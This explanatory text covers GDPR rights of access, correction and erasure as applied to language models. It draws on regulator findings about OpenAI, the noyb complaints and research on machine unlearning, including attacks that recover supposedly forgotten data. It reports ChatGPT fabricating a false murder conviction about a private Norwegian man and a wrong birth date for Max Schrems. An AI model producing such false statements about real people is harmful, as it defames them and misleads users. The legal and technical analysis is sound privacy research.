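Article 15 lets people ask whether a controller holds data about them and get a copy. Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected. Under Article 17, they can have data deleted if, for example, the controller no longer needs it or processed it unlawfully, with exceptions such as freedom of expression and legal claims. Article 21 lets them object to processing that relies on legitimate interests. The controller normally has one month to answer and can take two more months if the request is complex.

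### One request from the crawl to the answer

Suppose the Lyon company's filter missed the landlord's name in one copy of his tenant's complaint. A letting agency asks the model about him and gets the answer that he kept a tenant's deposit, which he had in fact returned. He asks the company to send him a copy of his data, correct the error and delete the data, and he objects to its use in further training.

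The company first searches its raw data and finds the landlord's name in forty posts, most of them about other men. Under Article 11, a controller that does not need to identify people for its own purposes need not gather extra information solely to comply with the GDPR. The EDPB applies this rule to scraped data, so a developer does not have to fulfil the rights in Articles 15 to 20 unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. The landlord sends the address of the forum page and his copy of the tenancy agreement, so the company can find the post and has to act. Someone who doesn't know where the developer found their data could not supply the page address. The exemption does not cover the right to object, which is in Article 21, but a company still has to find the data before it can exclude it.

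Correcting the post is awkward because it accurately records what the tenant wrote, and the company would be misquoting her if it changed the text. Deleting the company's copy is simpler and leaves her post on the forum.

The training set holds a second copy of the personal data, which the company has cleaned, cut into tokens and shuffled. If the company recorded the source of each piece, it can find the relevant pieces quickly. Otherwise it has to search the whole text again. It must also tell anyone who received the dataset about the deletion, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

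The model has no entry for the landlord. The table compares it with an ordinary table of customers.

| Right | In a customer table | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Software finds the row and prints it | Nobody can list everything the weights retain about a person; prompts reveal only part of it |
| Correction | A clerk overwrites one cell | Changing one answer alters weights that also affect other answers, and the error may return when a user words the question differently |
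| Deletion | The clerk deletes the row, and old backups expire | The example changed a vast number of weights slightly, and later examples changed the same weights again |
| Objection | A mark on the row excludes it from further use | The developer can leave the data out of the next training run, but the current model has already trained on it |

The EDPB acknowledges in its 2026 draft on scraping that "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model" with current techniques. A company can immediately check the model's answers and block any false ones.

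### How OpenAI handles requests

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a request made to OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train any model. The person who made the request complained to the Dutch data protection authority about the answer. OpenAI later explained that its training data has no index of people, and that it could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about the person. The search for the complainant's email address found nothing. In response to an objection, OpenAI promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

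The complainant did not answer the regulator's last letter, so the regulator treated the complaint as resolved and withdrawn. It closed the file in May 2025, almost two years after the original request. The complainant's silence is weak evidence that they were satisfied, and an amicable settlement does not establish that OpenAI's answer complied with the law.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), conducted with the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, examines the same procedures in more depth for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a person has a common name and no distinctive identifier, OpenAI tells them only whether the name appears in its training data. It argues that giving them more could disclose the data of someone else with the same name.

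When somebody asks for a correction, OpenAI checks whether ChatGPT gives the false information. It may then fine-tune the model. If that doesn't work, it puts the person's name or another verified detail on a blocklist, and filters check both prompts and answers against the list. It handles deletion requests by using the same blocklist and filtering future training data. It may refuse when the person is a public figure, which it generally judges by whether they have a Wikipedia page.

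The regulators still found a gap, because OpenAI would not block or correct anything that it could not link uniquely to the person asking. OpenAI gave no figures on how often that happened. The regulators considered the gap especially serious because many of the people concerned did not know that OpenAI had their data. OpenAI had also caused part of the difficulty itself by collecting so much data with few limits.

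### The noyb complaints

ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for Max Schrems, the founder of noyb. When he asked OpenAI to correct it, the company replied that it could not. It said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that this would also block everything else about him. On 29 April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure, and Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) quotes OpenAI as saying that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research".

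Another objection in the complaint was that OpenAI had not disclosed where the date came from. There may have been no source to disclose, because a model can produce a plausible birthday for someone without having retained the real one. But a person who receives no explanation cannot tell whether the company holds a false record or the model generated the date without any record.

OpenAI answered the access request in June 2024, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. The Austrian authority decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and an Irish complaint-handling unit took it over in January 2025. noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed the case as pending in December 2025.

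In the second, much more serious case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed with the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025, ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer named his real home town and gave the right number of sons, and the age gap between the two boys was close to the real one. OpenAI sent a standard reply to his complaint.

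He wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer and fine-tune the model, and to consider fining the company. By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had released a model that searches the web. This made the story less likely to recur, but the old conversation remained. The Irish authority has led the case since June 2025, according to noyb, and was still handling it in October 2026. No authority has yet ruled on either complaint.

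In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen asks whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data in the first place. The article's answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. Holmen's case looks easy under that test because the system's output about him read like a news report. A user who asks for a comic story in which their landlord robs a bank has a better argument that the result is fiction.

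### Blocking an answer

A filter takes effect within hours without changing the model, but it only matches words. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom an earlier version had falsely described as a convicted criminal. The block protected him, but it also removed every other Brian Hood from ChatGPT's answers. A filter on the landlord's name likewise blocks other people who share it, and it may still let through an answer about "the owner of the flat above the pharmacy". The company also has to keep his name on a list to suppress it.

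OpenAI can now block a single detail about a public figure without blocking the rest, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). That would have met Schrems's request fairly well. After a correction request, OpenAI can also steer the model to search the web when a prompt mentions the person.

Web search seems to improve accuracy. In OpenAI's tests, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reproduces, GPT-5-Thinking's error rate in short biographies was 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it. However, the biographies were of notable people. If a landlord has no web pages about him, a search will find nothing except, perhaps, the tenant's complaint.

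### Retraining and sharded training

Retraining the model from scratch without the landlord's post removes its influence completely. For a small model this may take days, so the Lyon company could collect requests and retrain every few months. The developer of a very large model can't retrain for each request, and in practice people wait for the next model. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023 and retired it in April 2025, so someone who objected soon after its release waited about two years. Retiring a model also does not by itself destroy its weights.

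Sharded training, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), reduces the computation needed for retraining. Suppose the company divides a million posts into ten equal shards and trains a separate model on each. To answer a question, it runs all ten models and combines their predictions, for instance by majority vote. If the landlord's post is in the fourth shard, the company deletes the post and retrains only the fourth model, since the other nine never trained on it. This takes a tenth of the work of retraining all ten.

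The company can reduce retraining further by dividing each shard into five slices, training on them in order and saving a copy of the model after each one. If the post is in the last slice, the company returns to the copy saved before that slice and repeats only the last stage of training. If training makes a single pass through the slices, deleting a post at a random position means repeating an average of three of the five stages, or 6% of the original work.

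The savings shrink when requests arrive together. Ten randomly placed posts fall in about 6.5 of the ten shards on average, so the company has to retrain most of its models. One person's posts may also be spread over several shards. The company could put everything about a person in one shard, but only if it knows which posts are theirs.

Bourtoule and colleagues measured speed-ups of 4.63 times on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times on pictures of house numbers. On ImageNet, the speed-up was only 1.36 times, with a small loss of accuracy. Each model learns from a fraction of the data, and running ten models takes about ten times as much computation as running one of the same size. These drawbacks are tolerable for a classifier that detects fraud, but they outweigh the speed-up for a large language model, which needs a great deal of data to write well.

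### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the trained model instead. *QUAIL* (2026) uses the standard terms "forget set" (*D_f*), for the examples whose influence should be removed, and "retain set" (*D_r*), for those whose knowledge the model should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training update on the forget set, so that each step makes the model worse at predicting the landlord's post.

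Done alone, this soon damages the model's French as well. Many methods therefore also train on the retain set. If ℓ is the prediction error, a common version minimises

−(average ℓ over *D_f*) + λ × (average ℓ over *D_r*),

where λ sets how much weight the company gives to preserving the rest. A low λ forgets more and spoils more. Nothing in the formula guarantees that the result resembles a model that never trained on the post, which is why researchers have to test it.

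#### Comparison with a retrained model

The best way to judge whether a model has unlearned data is to compare it with a model retrained without that data. To make this comparison practical, Pratyush Maini and colleagues fine-tuned models for *TOFU* (2024) on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then tried to make the models forget some of them. None of the methods they tested came close enough to the retrained model to count as effective unlearning.

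Membership inference allows a finer comparison. The tester calculates how well an attack distinguishes forgotten examples from examples the model never trained on, and does the same for the retrained model. MUSE, a 2024 benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books, expresses the difference as

PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model.

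PrivLeak should ideally be zero, meaning that the attack scores the same on the unlearned model as on the retrained one. If it scores 0.65 on the unlearned model and 0.50 on the retrained one, PrivLeak is 30%. A large negative value is also bad, because an unlearned model that is unusually poor at predicting a particular post reveals that somebody asked to have it removed. Only one of the eight methods in the original MUSE tests avoided severe leakage.

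#### Further training

A user who downloads a model can train it further. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy, so the other facts had evidently still been in the weights.

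#### Compression

Companies often round each weight of a finished model to 4 bits, which cuts the model's memory use to about a quarter. This rounding, called quantization, can accidentally undo unlearning. For a model with eight billion parameters, *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) gives a typical change from unlearning of about 0.000001 per weight and a gap of about 0.00084 between the permitted values after rounding. The change is about 800 times smaller than the gap, so nearly every weight rounds to the value it would have had without unlearning.

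Compressing a model can restore knowledge it was supposed to have forgotten. In a 2025 paper, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models treated with unlearning methods that also preserve usefulness. At full precision, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and this rose to 83% after 4-bit compression. *DurableUn* (2026) concludes that a test at full precision can certify a model as compliant even though the compressed version people use violates their privacy. Companies should therefore test the version they release.

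### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer unlearning methods withstand compression better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports MUSE scores for a method called MASC. A lower score means the model reproduces less of the forget set. The first column is derived from the other figures the paper reports.

| Test of MASC | Full precision | After 4-bit compression |
|---|---|---|
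| News, word for word | 1.10 | 5.79 |
| News, answers to questions | 19.37 | 28.80 |
| Books, word for word | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Books, answers to questions | 30.90 | 25.48 |

These scores need to be compared with those of the retrained model. In the original MUSE tests, a model that had never trained on the news articles scored about 21 for word-for-word reproduction and 33 on the questions, because some text is predictable. MASC's scores for news are lower than these even after compression. Its word-for-word score is low enough to suggest that the model may have forgotten too much, which a membership attack might detect.

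*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) addresses the same weakness by seeking changes that small disturbances to the weights do not reverse. It reports that the forgetting is much more durable and the model similarly useful.

An attack that changes how the model selects each word may be a more serious test than compression. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such an attack with full access to the model and recovered far more private information than compression did. With one unlearning method, the attack recovered more as unlearning went on. With some other settings it recovered nothing, so success depends heavily on details that an outsider would rarely know.

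Deleting a person's data from an image generator may mean removing one picture or removing the model's ability to draw that person at all. In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2025), Silas Alberti and colleagues studied how to remove single pictures. Their method stopped Stable Diffusion from reproducing memorised pictures for nearly 90% of the prompts they tested. This could help someone whose portrait the generator had memorised, but the method failed on the remaining prompts, and the tests did not cover every prompt an attacker might try.

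Removing a whole subject seems less stable. *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025) found that subjects removed from image generators can return when somebody fine-tunes the model on unrelated material. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) showed that a treated model can still produce high-quality pictures of a supposedly removed subject when given the right starting noise. Like cyclic denoising, this attack needs more control over the model than a web service usually gives.

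| Remedy | Influence of the data on the weights | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Unchanged | Very low | Paraphrases, namesakes, downloaded models |
| Full retraining | Gone, if the developer found every copy | The whole training run | Too expensive for each request to a large model |
| Sharded training | Gone, if the developer found every copy | A tenth of the training for one deletion among ten shards | Many requests at once; weaker models that cost more to run |
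| Approximate unlearning | Reduced by an uncertain amount | Low | Further training, compression and attacks with access to the weights |

Differential privacy limits each record's influence in advance, but it does not remove a record when someone asks.

### Is suppression erasure?

The GDPR does not define erasure. Austria's data protection authority decided in 2018 that a controller need not physically destroy data if it permanently removes the link to the person. This decision helps developers who use effective unlearning more than those who use a filter. Filtering looks more like "restriction of processing", a separate right in Article 18 under which the controller keeps the data but limits its use.

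Developers reply that the harm comes from a model's answers, since nobody reads the landlord's name in a list of weights. They add that destroying a model used by millions of people to remove one sentence would be disproportionate. The Hamburg authority takes the view that models contain no personal data, which would leave nothing in the weights to erase. OpenAI similarly told the Canadian regulators that its models do not store copies of their training data. The extraction experiments are evidence against both claims, and noyb objects that a company that only hides false information is still processing it internally.

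The better answer depends on what the model has retained. The claim that Holmen committed murder probably appeared in no training document, so there was no record to delete. The remedy is to stop the model from generating the claim, which suppression combined with reliable sources can do. If a model has memorised Odile's telephone number, blocking the number hardly counts as erasure, because it protects her only as long as the filter works and nobody else has the weights.

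Regulators have so far been pragmatic. ITPro's *ChatGPT needs ‘right to be forgotten’ tools to survive, Italian regulators demand* reports that in 2023 the Italian authority made correction and deletion tools a condition for ChatGPT's return. The authority accepted deletion where correction was technically impossible. France's CNIL advised in 2025 that output filters can be an alternative when retraining would be disproportionate. The EDPB's draft relies on output filters for sensitive data for now. The EDPB adds that unlearning could replace filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee deletion, which none of the approximate methods above does.

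Canada's federal regulator accepted blocklists and filtering of future training data as an adequate way to handle deletion, on the understanding that OpenAI keeps looking for something better. Canadian law has no explicit right to deletion, only rights to withdraw consent and to have data kept no longer than necessary, so the regulator's conclusion is an imperfect guide to Article 17. Quebec's regulator also considered the complaint about individual rights conditionally resolved, but it decides disputes over particular requests case by case. The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI had not obtained consent for the scraped data and could not obtain it, a problem that no procedure for handling later requests can fix.

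The Lyon company therefore has a reasonable answer for the landlord if it deletes the post, blocks the accusation now and tells him the date by which a retrained model will replace the current one. If it has published the weights, it can still do all this, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.
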